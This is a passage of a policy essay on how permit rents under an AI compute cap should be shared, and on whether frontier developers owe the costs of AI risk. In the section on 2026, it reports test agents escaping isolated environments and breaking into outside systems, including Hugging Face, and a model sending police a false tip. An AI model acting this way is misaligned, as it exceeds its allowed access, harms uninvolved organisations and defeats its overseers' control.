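Cohen objects to the incentive argument itself, as used to defend the British government's decision in 1988 to cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut said that high earners would work harder and the poor would benefit. Cohen doesn't dispute this prediction, but asks how it sounds when a rich person makes it to a poor one. He compares it with a kidnapper telling a child's parents that children belong with their parents, that he will return theirs only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. Each statement may be true, but the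 kidnapper can't justify himself by saying that he will return the child only if they pay, because he is the one who makes that true. Cohen sees major differences between a kidnapper and a high earner, but thinks that a rich person who threatens to work less also has to justify the threat.

Cohen distinguishes two readings of Rawls's difference principle. On the lax reading, an inequality is necessary if the poor would be worse off without it, given how the rich intend to behave. On the strict reading, it must be necessary regardless of anyone's intentions. Cohen imagines a doctor who could earn £40,000 but knows that £15,000 would cover his needs and the job's special burdens. If the doctor sincerely believes in the difference principle, Cohen argues, he should take the £15,000 and leave the rest for people who need it more. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*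 (2009) describes a conversation in which Cohen agreed that the principle is really a compromise with injustice.

Cohen deliberately leaves out returns on capital, so his objection doesn't directly cover chip investors, but much of it seems to carry over. An investor who lends money for a fab gives up the use of that money and may lose it, which is a burden like those Cohen allows for. In the example, the 1 that covers a unit's costs includes payment for this burden. An investor who refuses to build safer chips unless she also gets the other 2 would find this harder to justify to a Malawian farmer.

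Some defenders of Rawls think that Cohen asks too much. Lloyd, in *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, argues that Cohen misunderstands both the purpose of the difference principle and how liberal Rawls's ideal society is. The article covers decisions about investment as well as work. On a view like this, just institutions can tax investors and set the terms on which they trade, but citizens who obey the rules don't have to run their whole economic lives for the benefit of the worst off.

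Cohen thinks the incentive argument is a problem among people who belong to one community and owe each other justifications. It is much less of a problem between people who treat each other as outsiders, as governments often do when they negotiate. If Bloc A sees Bloc C as an outsider, it can say that it will sign only if permits follow holdings, and leave Bloc C to decide whether the safety is worth accepting that condition, but it can't also call the condition fair.

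A large quota for Bloc A might help the poorest only if Bloc A would otherwise refuse to sign, since a cap without Bloc A would protect nobody. The quota would then be acceptable on the lax reading but not on the strict one, because Bloc A could sign without the large quota. Cohen thinks poor people who face such an offer can reasonably take it or turn it down out of self-respect, but can't tell the rich that the offer itself is reasonable. Bloc C could likewise accept its eight permits for the sake of the cap, without calling the offer reasonable, and still press for more at the next review.

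## Who owns the scarcity rent

If trade works, the same 80 units will run whether Bloc C accepts eight permits or holds out for 63. The blocs are therefore bargaining mostly over money, namely the scarcity rent. Economists use "rent" to mean income above the minimum needed to keep someone supplying a thing. Land is the standard example, as *A Georgist Approach to Emissions Rights* explains. Part of what a tenant pays covers the building and its upkeep, and the rest pays for a location that no landlord made. A compute cap fixes the supply of computing, as nature fixes the supply of land, however much people are willing to pay.

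### How large the rent is

The 80 running units in the worked example earn a scarcity rent of 2 each, or 160 a year, which goes to whoever holds the permits:

| | Permits by holdings | Rent | Permits by population | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 60 | 120 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Bloc B | 12 | 24 | 13.6 | 27.2 |
| Bloc C | 8 | 16 | 63.2 | 126.4 |
| World | 80 | 160 | 80 | 160 |

Anyone who runs a unit recovers its costs and earns a normal return under both rules, so the dispute is over the 160.

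AI users pay the scarcity rent. Suppose customers in Bloc C buy the output of 20 units, twice what the bloc's own chips could produce, and their bills include 40 a year in scarcity rent. If permits are allocated by chip holdings, Bloc C earns only 16 from its eight permits, so it pays the other blocs a net 24 a year. Grandfathering would then leave poorer countries without a share of the gains, and their hospitals and firms would also be sending money to the owners of Bloc A's chips.

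The 160 doesn't include the profit chip makers were already earning before the cap. Nvidia made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, because few rivals could match its chips and customers wanted more of them than the factories could make. In the example, cloud companies paid for that profit in the price of their chips, so it is already counted in the cost of 1. A government that thinks Nvidia earns too much can tax it without a treaty.

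Cloud companies may also have earned more than their costs before the cap. In the example, withholding 10 units raised the price of a unit's output from 3 to 3.5. If the price falls at the same rate when more units run, the output of each of the 100 units running before the treaty sold for 2, which was 1 above cost. The owners could say that they would have earned half of the later rent of 2 without the treaty. But shortages lead companies to add chips, and the price would have fallen to 1, the owners' cost, once the world had 120 units. At recent growth rates, that would have taken about two months. Growing demand could have made the shortage last longer, but the owners' claim to this money would still weaken with every year of the treaty.

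### Free permits, auctions and taxes

Governments can give permits away, auction them, or replace them with a tax on running chips. The method determines who receives the rent, but users pay 3 in every case as long as 80 units run, because the price depends on how much they want the output of 80 units.

If a government gives its cloud companies 60 permits that each earn 2 a year, it gives them 120 a year, and most of that goes to their shareholders, wherever they live. The gift is larger if the permits are permanent. An investor who wants a 10 per cent return and expects the cap to last would pay about 20 for each permit, so the 60 permits would be worth about 1,200 on the day the companies received them.

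In an auction, companies would bid up to 2 for a one-year permit, and the sale would raise the whole 160. This moves the money from companies to a public body, but it doesn't determine which countries benefit. If quotas are grandfathered and each government auctions its own, Bloc A's treasury still collects 120. If an international body sells all 80 permits, the parties must agree on how to divide the proceeds, and they can again argue for dividing by holdings or by population.

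An auction also needs competition. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and if they agreed not to bid above 1.5, the sale would raise only 120. The auctioneer could set a minimum price, but it would have to guess what a permit was worth.

A tax of 2 on each running unit would raise the same 160 if officials calculated it correctly. If they set it at 1.5, companies would run units until the output sold for 2.5, which means 90 units instead of 80 on the same assumption about prices. This is a serious weakness in a safety treaty, because running too many chips matters more than raising too little revenue. The parties could combine the methods by fixing the number of permits and taxing the income from them. A 75 per cent tax on the rent would recover 120 of the 160 even if companies received every permit free.

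A public body could still lose some of the rent to chip makers. When cloud companies replace worn-out chips, Nvidia might raise its prices enough to increase the yearly cost of running a unit from 1 to 1.5. Companies would then bid only 1.5 for a permit, and once they had replaced all their chips, 40 of the 160 in yearly rent would go to Nvidia. Competition from other chip makers would limit this, as would the example's 20 idle units while they lasted.

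Rent also leaks to existing owners if people need permits only to build new units, because those owners can sell their output at the higher price without having paid for a permit. Suppose the world had exactly 80 units when the cap began, and 16 of them wore out each year. Their owners would collect rent on 80 units in the first year, 64 in the second, and so on down to 16 in the fifth, which adds up to three full years of rent on all 80. Plan A sells permits to build, so it has this leak, but the amount would be small because its cap is so far above the present stock.

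### Power companies in the European carbon market

When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, it gave away nearly all the allowances, and member states could auction at most 5 per cent in the first three years. Companies could sell the allowances they did not use, which many people overlooked when they expected free allowances to keep electricity cheap. A coal-fired power station emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. With allowances at €20 a tonne, each megawatt-hour used up allowances the company could have sold for €18, so it wanted €18 more for the electricity.

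In 2006 the economists Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of this cost, so customers were paying for allowances that the companies had received for free. Two years later the consultancy Point Carbon, in a study for the environmental group WWF, expected power companies in Britain, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland to gain between €23 billion and €71 billion from 2008 to 2012. The range is wide because the gain depends on the price of allowances. In the market's early years governments had issued too many allowances and, as Christoph recounts, prices crashed, which wiped out most of the rent.

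The companies had not cheated, since even a firm in fierce competition would have raised its prices. A cloud company with free compute permits would be in the same position. It would charge 3 for output that cost it 1 to produce, because it could otherwise sell the permit for 2. Governments could order it to charge 1, but then far more people would want the output than it could serve. The rent would go to the customers it chose, which might be its own advertising department or start-ups it favoured.

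Nuclear and hydroelectric stations gained too, because they needed no allowances but sold their electricity at the higher price. The equivalent under a compute cap might be a company that trained a large model before the treaty and is allowed to keep it. The model would become more valuable because rivals would need scarce permits to train a competitor. An auction wouldn't collect this rent because the company wouldn't need to bid, so the parties would have to tax the rent separately or require the company to open up the model.

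From 2013 most European power companies had to buy their allowances, which moved the rent to national treasuries. The rules for 2013 to 2020 still gave 88 per cent of the allowances for auction to member states in proportion to their past emissions, 10 per cent to poorer members, and 2 per cent to states that had cut emissions early. A similar rule for compute might distribute 90 per cent of the permits by holdings and the other 10 per cent to Bloc C. Bloc A would then collect 108 of the 160, Bloc B 21.6 and Bloc C 30.4. Bloc C would get nearly twice as much as under pure grandfathering, but less than a quarter of what it would get by population.

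### Quotas on clothes and cars

The textile trade is an example of one country setting a limit and another handing out the permits. From 1974, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit the clothes and textiles they imported from each poorer country. The limits raised clothing prices in American shops. The United States could have collected the resulting scarcity rent by auctioning import licences or charging a tariff, but it usually let exporting governments issue the licences. Their firms sold fewer clothes at higher prices and kept the rent. Hong Kong gave most of its licences to firms that had exported before, some of which made money by selling them to others.

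The economist Robert Feenstra estimated the rents on American imports of textiles and clothing at $4 billion to $6.1 billion a year around 1985. He estimated the rents on Japanese cars at $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion. Japan had agreed in 1981 to send no more than 1.68 million cars a year to the United States, which let its carmakers charge more for each one.

American officials had a reason to let exporters keep the rent. An importing country that raised tariffs on its own could expect retaliation or demands for compensation, while exporters that kept the rent had less to complain about. In a compute treaty, Bloc A could likewise offer to accept a cap if its companies keep the 120. Bloc C might agree for the sake of safety, just as American officials gave up the rents to protect carmakers and textile mills. But Japan's carmakers had not earned the rent by making better cars, and a payment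 of this kind needs to be only as large as it takes to get the other side to sign. The parties could also make it temporary; the textile rents ended with the quotas in 2005.

### What AI proposals do with the money

Plan A would pay out most of its permit revenue to citizens. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies under the plan, with no single world regulator. The American government would therefore presumably collect the fees on American permits. Plan A presents this money as very important because, in its scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

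The dividend would also go to people in other countries, but they would receive less than Americans. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that American adults would each receive $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. The American government would also pay about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 each a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it would be having a similar boom of its own. The payment to each American adult would reach $10 million a year by 2040, according to *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast interview with two of the plan's authors.

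These sums depend on economic growth far beyond anything in history, so the ratio between them is more informative. In 2035 an American would receive 100 times as much as a Kenyan. In the worked example, grandfathering gives Bloc A about 150 times as much rent per person as Bloc C. An auction with a universal dividend can therefore leave countries almost as unequal as free permits for chip owners, even though it treats people within the United States equally. With about 270 million American adults, the payments for 2035 would come to roughly $270 trillion for Americans and $40 trillion for people abroad. Splitting the same money equally among all recipients would give each about $73,000.

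Plan A apparently proposes a smaller payment for foreigners because it is more plausible, not because they deserve less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that the plan's appendix gives no other reason. Plan A may be right about what an American president would accept. In *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, a founder of that group writes that the United States is the country able to tax the main AI companies, and that the politics of its foreign aid are "unbelievably bleak". But a plan for what governments should do can fairly ask for more than they are likely to accept, as Plan A does when it asks two rival powers to open their datacentres to each other.

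According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the dividend helps make the average human about 200 times richer during the 2030s. If "average" means total wealth divided by population, the dividend hardly affects it, because it only moves money between people. The payments matter for the typical person, who lives outside the United States.

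Other proposals would share AI wealth within one country. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in New York, proposed direct payments to Americans, arguing that they have a stake in the gains (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). His plan doesn't depend on a compute cap. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues instead for a global dividend, because AI could concentrate wealth and break the link between work and income worldwide.

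Alaska has the best-known working dividend. It invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays residents from it each year. The state first planned to pay residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so payments would have ranged from $50 to $1,050. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982, and Alaska has paid every eligible resident the same amount since. The ruling applied the US Constitution to residents of one state, and no court could give someone in Malawi the same right to an equal dividend.

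The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka liken Plan A's scheme to a capital tax with a basic income in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They see one advantage over an ordinary tax. A company must buy the permit before it builds, so it has fewer chances to hide the machine or move its profits abroad. In their model of an economy where machines do all the essential work, almost all income comes from capital. A tax that takes half of that income and shares it equally cuts the variance of incomes (a measure of how far they spread) to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The dividend must grow with capital income, and they expect owners to lobby against that.

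A permit price takes only the rent, so owners keep replacing their chips. A tax on all income from capital also takes part of the normal return, so it can discourage people from building.

Growiec and his colleagues also allow for foreign-owned machines. Income that leaves a country can make its residents more equal, but only by making them poorer on average. If an American company owned the only datacentre in Kenya and its permits, Kenyans might be as equal as before while the rent went to shareholders in California. Kenya would have little to pay out as a national dividend unless its government held the permits or taxed them.

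Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditing, evaluation facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them, rather than pay it to people. He doesn't say how much each country should get or who would decide. In the example, a tenth of the auction revenue would be 16 a year, as much as Bloc C's entire rent under grandfathering. Spending it this way could make the cap easier to enforce, since inspectors need trained people in every country where someone could hide chips. But a government that receives auditors has not received a share of the wealth, and the countries that paid for the auditors would also benefit from their work.

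Athens faced a similar choice in 483 BC, after miners found a rich seam of silver at Laurium. Aristides proposed sharing the profit among the citizens, and Themistocles wanted to spend it on warships. Themistocles won, and three years later the ships helped defeat the Persian fleet at Salamis. If a treaty protected everyone, there might likewise be a good case for spending some of the rent on it before paying anyone a dividend.

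### Control of the payments

Recipients also need to know whether the money will keep coming. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares schemes by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. A basic income gives citizens little control beyond their votes for the politicians who set it. A state investment fund can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Under universal basic capital, people own shares themselves, so they don't need the state to pass on the income.

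Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to fear that governments will stop supporting citizens once their labour has little value, because every developed country already pays large sums to retired and disabled people. This argument is weaker for payments to people abroad. A retired American can vote against a politician who cuts her pension, but a Kenyan who receives $10,000 a year from Washington can't vote in American elections. If Plan A's foreign payments depend on an annual decision by Congress, they are closer to aid than to ownership.

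Bloc C would have more control if its governments held permits and sold them each year, since Bloc A's companies would have to pay before running their chips. Individuals could also hold shares in a common pool of permits. Growiec and his colleagues warn against letting people sell these shares, because the wealthy would buy them up and the scheme would stop reducing inequality.

### Claims to the money

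Chip owners have a claim to recover their costs, and probably to the 12 a year that would compensate them for the idle units. Paying the 12 from auction revenue would leave 148 of the 160. Their best argument for more is that the treaty needs their consent.

States can argue that the rent belongs to them because permits are worth nothing unless governments enforce the limit. They already keep the proceeds when they auction radio frequencies. But if China stopped enforcing its own cap, American permits would soon lose much of their value, so neither government produces the rent on its territory by itself. States have a stronger claim to recover what they spend on enforcement. If inspections cost 10 a year, the parties could take that from the 148 before dividing the rest.

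The American writer Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that the rent of land belongs to everyone. Nobody made the land, and a plot in the middle of a city becomes valuable because other people live and work around it, whatever its owner does. He proposed leaving owners their land and buildings and taxing away the rent: "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent." His argument applies better to permits than the argument from the atmosphere applies to chips. It requires only that chip owners did not create the extra 2, which is true, so the chips need not be common property. Owners would keep their chips and the 1 that pays for running them. The argument is less clear about how to divide the money, because people don't all give up the same amount by staying within the limit.

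George's tax hurts someone who has just bought a plot at full price, because that price included the future rent and the seller keeps the money. People who bought New York taxi medallions for $1 million also lost future rent they had paid for when ride-hailing apps arrived. Permits would create the same problem as soon as their first owners sold them. The treaty parties can avoid it by issuing permits that expire after a year, or by settling who gets the rent before they issue any.

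People who bear the remaining risk may also have a claim. The 80 units that keep running still pose some danger, and nobody in Bloc C agreed to it. A catastrophe would be as likely to kill a Malawian as a Californian, so if people deserve payment for the risk, each should probably receive about the same amount. But the rent depends on how much users want compute, and it could be far smaller or larger than fair payment for the risk. A cap that made compute much safer might also make it scarcer, which would raise the rent even though the danger had fallen.

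Future people would bear some of the risk too, and an annual dividend gives them nothing. George wrote that the living could not grant away the rights of those who come after them, "for what are we but tenants for a day?" A fund like Alaska's could invest the 160 and pay out only the returns. Saving makes particular sense because the rent may not last long. If researchers learned to control AI and governments lifted the cap in ten years, the permits would be worthless, but the fund would still pay out returns.

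## Responsibility for creating the risk

If people who live with the danger from AI can claim part of the scarcity rent, the companies that created the danger may owe part of it. Under grandfathering, those companies would instead collect a large share of the rent. Climate philosophers have long debated a similar case, in which a few countries did far more than the rest to cause a danger that everyone shares, and have proposed three main principles for dividing the cost.

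### Three principles from the climate debate

The contributor-pays principle, which climate writers usually call "polluter pays", says that those who caused a problem should bear the cost of dealing with it. In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. He argues that people who gain by imposing costs on others without their consent have taken an unfair advantage, and should carry extra burdens at least equal to it. In 1974 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a weaker rule that only requires polluters to include the cost of future pollution in their prices.

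Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources contribute the most, whoever caused the problem. Shue imagines three parties with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and supposes that the poorest needs $750 to survive. Charging all three an equal rate of one third would leave the poorest with $600. He therefore thinks richer parties should usually pay at a higher rate.

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gained from a harmful activity should help pay for the harm, even if they did not carry it out. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, points out that the three principles divide the burdens of climate change in broadly similar ways, since rich countries emitted the most, gained the most and can best afford to pay.

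The three rules would divide the bill for AI quite differently. A contributor-pays rule would charge the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and the American and Chinese governments to the extent that they encouraged these companies or failed to restrain them. A beneficiary-pays rule would also charge Nvidia's shareholders, businesses that use AI, and governments that have gained from the boom. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Under an ability-to-pay rule, Norway and Switzerland would pay a lot even though they have no leading AI developers, and a young AI company that still loses money would pay little.

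### The case against frontier developers

The contributor-pays argument about compute has four premises:

1. Frontier developers increased the risk of an AI catastrophe.
2. They knew, or should have known, that they were doing so.
3. A compute cap is part of the cost of dealing with that risk.
4. People who knowingly create a danger should bear the cost of dealing with it.
5. So the more a developer contributed to the risk, the more it should pay, or the fewer permits it should receive.

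If the argument is sound, the past computing of Bloc A's developers should count against the bloc. Grandfathering would instead reward it with 120 a year in scarcity rent.

The argument also affects any compensation for owners of idle chips. A developer that helped make the cap necessary would have a much weaker claim than a hospital that bought chips to read scans.

### Risk and harm

The mess Shue describes already exists, because industrial countries have warmed the planet and people in Bangladesh are suffering some of the harm. No AI catastrophe has happened, so a developer could say that there is nothing to clean up.

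But precautions cost money too. If a man stores explosives in his flat and his neighbours have to hire a guard until the police can remove the explosives, he owes them the guard's wages even if nothing explodes. Under a compute cap, governments have to pay inspectors, and a clinic in Bloc C pays 3 for computing that sold for 2 before the treaty. These are costs of dealing with AI risk only if governments adopted the cap for that purpose. A cap meant to save energy, like Bornstein and Bedi's, would need a different argument.

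The developers' better reply is that computing does not accumulate as carbon dioxide does. Page reports that rich countries produced roughly three-quarters of the carbon dioxide people emitted between 1750 and 2005, and much of it is still in the air. If a company trained a large model in 2024, did no harm with it and has since deleted it, the danger from that model has passed. The treaty limits chips because of what developers might do next.

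Some of the danger lasts, however. A company may still be running its old models, and if it published them, anyone can keep a copy. Other developers can use the methods it discovered, and its success may have pushed rivals to train larger models. Liability for past conduct should therefore depend mainly on the danger that remains. This weakens the case for cutting quotas in proportion to past FLOP, since two training runs of the same size can leave very different dangers behind.

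### What AI agents did in 2026

Developers have also caused some actual harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. About 700 agents took part in breaking out of a supposedly isolated environment and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

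Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). A Meta model entered another company's systems and made changes there. Google has also acknowledged unauthorised access by one of its models.

The victims had not agreed to take part in these tests, so they suffered the kind of harm without consent that Shue has in mind. But the known damage is tiny compared with the catastrophe that a cap is meant to prevent, and the injured organisations can seek compensation without a treaty.

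The incidents are also poor evidence that responsibility grows with computing power. Meta, Google and Anthropic blamed test environments that someone had wrongly left connected to the internet. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site that received it marked it as spam and never passed it on, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). A company with few chips could therefore have done more of this kind of harm than one with many, if its testers were less careful.

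### What the developers knew

Factory owners in 1850 could not have known that burning coal would warm the planet. Shue would still hold industrial countries responsible for the damage, because he distinguishes responsibility from punishment. In his view, it would be unfair to punish an ignorant polluter by charging double damages, but expecting someone else to clean up would treat that person as a servant.

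In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) thinks it is too harsh to make people pay in full for harm they could not have known they were causing. He imagines that stepping on a certain spot harms someone on the other side of the world. Making an innocent walker pay seems unfair, but less so if she also benefited from the step. Caney would therefore charge excusably ignorant people no more than they gained. If a university gained 5 from training an early model that added 50 to other people's costs, it would owe at most 5.

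Frontier developers need this protection much less. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, as Scher and colleagues note. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and their companies then trained larger models.

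They can reply that they were warning about future systems far more capable than the ones they had built, and knew only that they might be adding to the danger. Caney discusses a similar difficulty with emissions. People who had reason to think their emissions might be harmful seem to owe less than people who knew they were, but he sees no obvious way to decide how much less.

Judging a company's knowledge by whether its leaders signed a warning would also be unfair, because companies whose leaders kept quiet would owe less than those whose leaders spoke up. A fairer test would be what any frontier developer should have known. The 2023 statement was public, so from then on every large developer had reason to take the danger seriously, whether or not its leaders had signed.

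Some climate writers argue that past ignorance does not matter, because heavy emitters carried on after they learned the facts and would evidently have done so had they known earlier. AI developers' conduct since 2023 would support a similar argument about their earlier work. Caney objects that people should have a fair chance to act rightly before anyone treats them as wrongdoers. If he is right, a company's early training runs should not count against it merely because its later runs do.

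### Measuring a contribution

Page thinks it relatively easy to work out how much each country has contributed to warming, but AI risk has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose the treaty parties spend 20 a year on inspections and safety research, and want to charge the blocs according to their contributions. Even if they agree to count chips, they have to decide which chips:

| What counts as a contribution | Bloc A's share | Bloc A's bill |
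|---|---|---|
| All chips held when the treaty begins | 75% | 15 |
| The last 20 units, if Bloc A bought 18 of them | 90% | 18 |
| Chips beyond a population share of the 80 permits | 98% | 19.6 |

The last rule resembles one that the charity Oxfam proposed in 2007 for the costs of adapting to climate change. Oxfam counted only emissions above 2 tonnes per person per year, which made the United States responsible for 51.4 per cent of the problem. Page objects that Oxfam gave no reason for choosing that threshold. A population share of permits would be just as hard to defend to Bloc A, which could say the rule assumes equal shares from the start.

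The choice changes Bloc A's bill by less than 5. The larger problem is that chips are a poor measure of danger, since many of them only choose advertisements. Training compute is a better guide, but it would understate the contribution of a developer that reached the same ability with fewer FLOP. The parties could instead count the abilities of finished models, but that would leave out published methods such as the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017 and almost all large language models now use. Publishing it may have done more to spread advanced AI than any single training run.

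Caney's general answer is that such difficulties show we should apply the principle cautiously, not that it is wrong, and that anyone who wants to prevent a harm needs to know what causes it anyway. The second point is only partly true of a compute cap. Negotiators need a rough idea of how dangerous computing is in total to set the cap, but to bill companies they would also need to know how much of the danger came from each one.

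### Benefits and shared causes

Developers can say that their critics ignore the good they have done. AI has helped doctors and programmers, and several of the companies publish AI safety research. Shue considers a similar defence of industrialisation, which also brought medicines and machines to poor countries. He answers that poor countries mostly had to pay for them, often by going into debt. AI companies also charge for much of what they provide, but they give away some models and safety research. It would be reasonable to reduce what a developer owes for research that others can use, though less so for work that mainly made its own product easier to sell.

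Others also contributed to the danger. Customers paid for the models, investors paid for the datacentres, and governments subsidised the chips. Irregular, an outside firm that tested models for several of the companies, may bear some blame for the 2026 incidents. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes the firm's spokesperson as calling three incidents "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

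When several parties create a risk together, each may owe less, but each still owes something. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race to build superintelligence because it would go ahead without him. If that were a good excuse, every competitor could use it, and nobody would be responsible for the race.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers developers a stronger defence. It compares AI to the telephone system and the electricity grid, whose owners do not have to compensate people for crimes that customers commit with them. This seems fair if a criminal misuses a model despite reasonable safeguards. The comparison does not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test. The paper also accepts that Google should pay if its datacentre exploded through negligence and damaged a neighbour's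 house.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. For most risks, the experts gave primary responsibility for addressing them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These answers don't establish who created the risks, because someone can be well placed to prevent a danger without having caused it.

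Home states may also owe something for what they failed to prevent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause a catastrophe, even without conclusive evidence of the danger. On that view, the American government couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing out that private companies trained the models. But taxpayers who had no part in the decision would pay the government's bill, so it should be smaller than the developers'.

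Some of the cost would remain even if the parties billed every responsible company in full, because a developer may have gone bankrupt and early researchers may have been excusably ignorant of the risk. Climate policy has a similar gap, which Caney calls the Remainder. It includes the emissions of people now dead, warming that humans did not cause, and emissions that poor people need to make. He would charge the Remainder to the rich, and more heavily to those whose wealth came from endangering the climate, since they can't argue that they came by it fairly. Under the same rule, a shipping company and an equally wealthy AI company would both pay toward the leftover cost of AI safety, but the AI company would pay more.

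Caney would excuse poor people from many costs. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that this ignores whether emissions are hard or easy to avoid. A laboratory in a poor country might need to train a model to detect a local disease, but it could easily disconnect its agents from the internet while testing them. On Knight's view, its poverty would be a better excuse for the training than for leaving the agents connected.

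### A smaller quota, a levy or liability

Treaty parties that accept the argument could make contributors pay in three ways. Suppose that permits follow holdings and that Bloc A must cover the whole 20:

| Instrument | Effect in the example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller quota | Bloc A receives 50 permits instead of 60 | Anyone in Bloc A who needs a permit |
| Levy | Frontier developers in Bloc A pay 20 a year | The companies that the treaty names |
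| Liability | A company pays for the damage its systems do | That company, or its insurer |

Ten permits are worth 20 a year, so the smaller quota and the levy cost Bloc A the same amount if permits trade freely. If they don't, Bloc A would have to switch off ten more units under the smaller quota, and those units might serve hospitals or belong to start-ups that never trained a dangerous model. Cutting a quota is also a poor way to collect a large bill from a bloc that receives few permits. Under a population rule, Bloc A gets 3.2 permits, worth 6.4, so taking all of them would leave 13.6 unpaid.

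Shue's distinction between responsibility and punishment also applies here. Taking ten permits from Bloc A until it has covered its share of the costs would hold it responsible, but if it lost 30, the other 20 would be a punishment. Punishment requires proof that the people who suffer it did wrong, which treaty negotiators are badly placed to judge. A permanent cut would be even harder to defend, because Americans who are now children would still have less computing power as a result of tests that OpenAI ran in 2026.

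A levy is easier to aim at the right companies and to end once they have paid. It would still leave Bloc A with 100 of the 120 it would get under grandfathering. A bloc whose signature the treaty needs might therefore accept it, but anyone who thinks contributors to the risk should not profit from a limit they made necessary would want to take far more.

Liability avoids the problem of measuring everyone's contribution, because a court looks at one company and the damage it did. Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack are testing this approach. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, and OpenAI called the case without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants OpenAI to change its practices,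 give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. He also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed attacks and that no court had ruled on the claims.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. This doesn't excuse OpenAI for what its own agents did, and it is a better argument for making all frontier developers share the cost of inspections than for letting one of them off.

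Ordinary liability usually requires the victim to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, instead proposes strict liability, under which developers would pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is held inside a company's laboratory. Critics object that a company that took every precaution would then owe as much as a reckless one that did the same damage.

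The greatest weakness of liability is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly liable for damage that one company couldn't pay for, much as American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. If a company could pay for only 30% of the damage it caused, the others would pay the remaining 70%. This would give them a reason to watch one another, though careful companies would also pay for careless ones. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a different approach, in which courts charge a company extra when a small accident reveals a larger danger. Suppose an accident costs its victim $1 million, and the same fault had a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The company would pay $1 million for the accident and $10 million for the risk.

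Even these schemes fail if a disaster leaves nobody alive to collect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that fear of such a disaster may do little to slow a race, because a company can't protect itself by letting a rival go first if the disaster would ruin both whichever one caused it. The paper suggests making developers put money at risk beforehand, for example in escrow. A treaty could require such a deposit with each permit for high-stakes training. A developer that let its agents break into outside systems would lose part of the deposit, so regulators could penalize dangerous conduct without having to decide who had contributed most to the risk in the past.

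## Common heritage of mankind and permanent sovereignty as legal models

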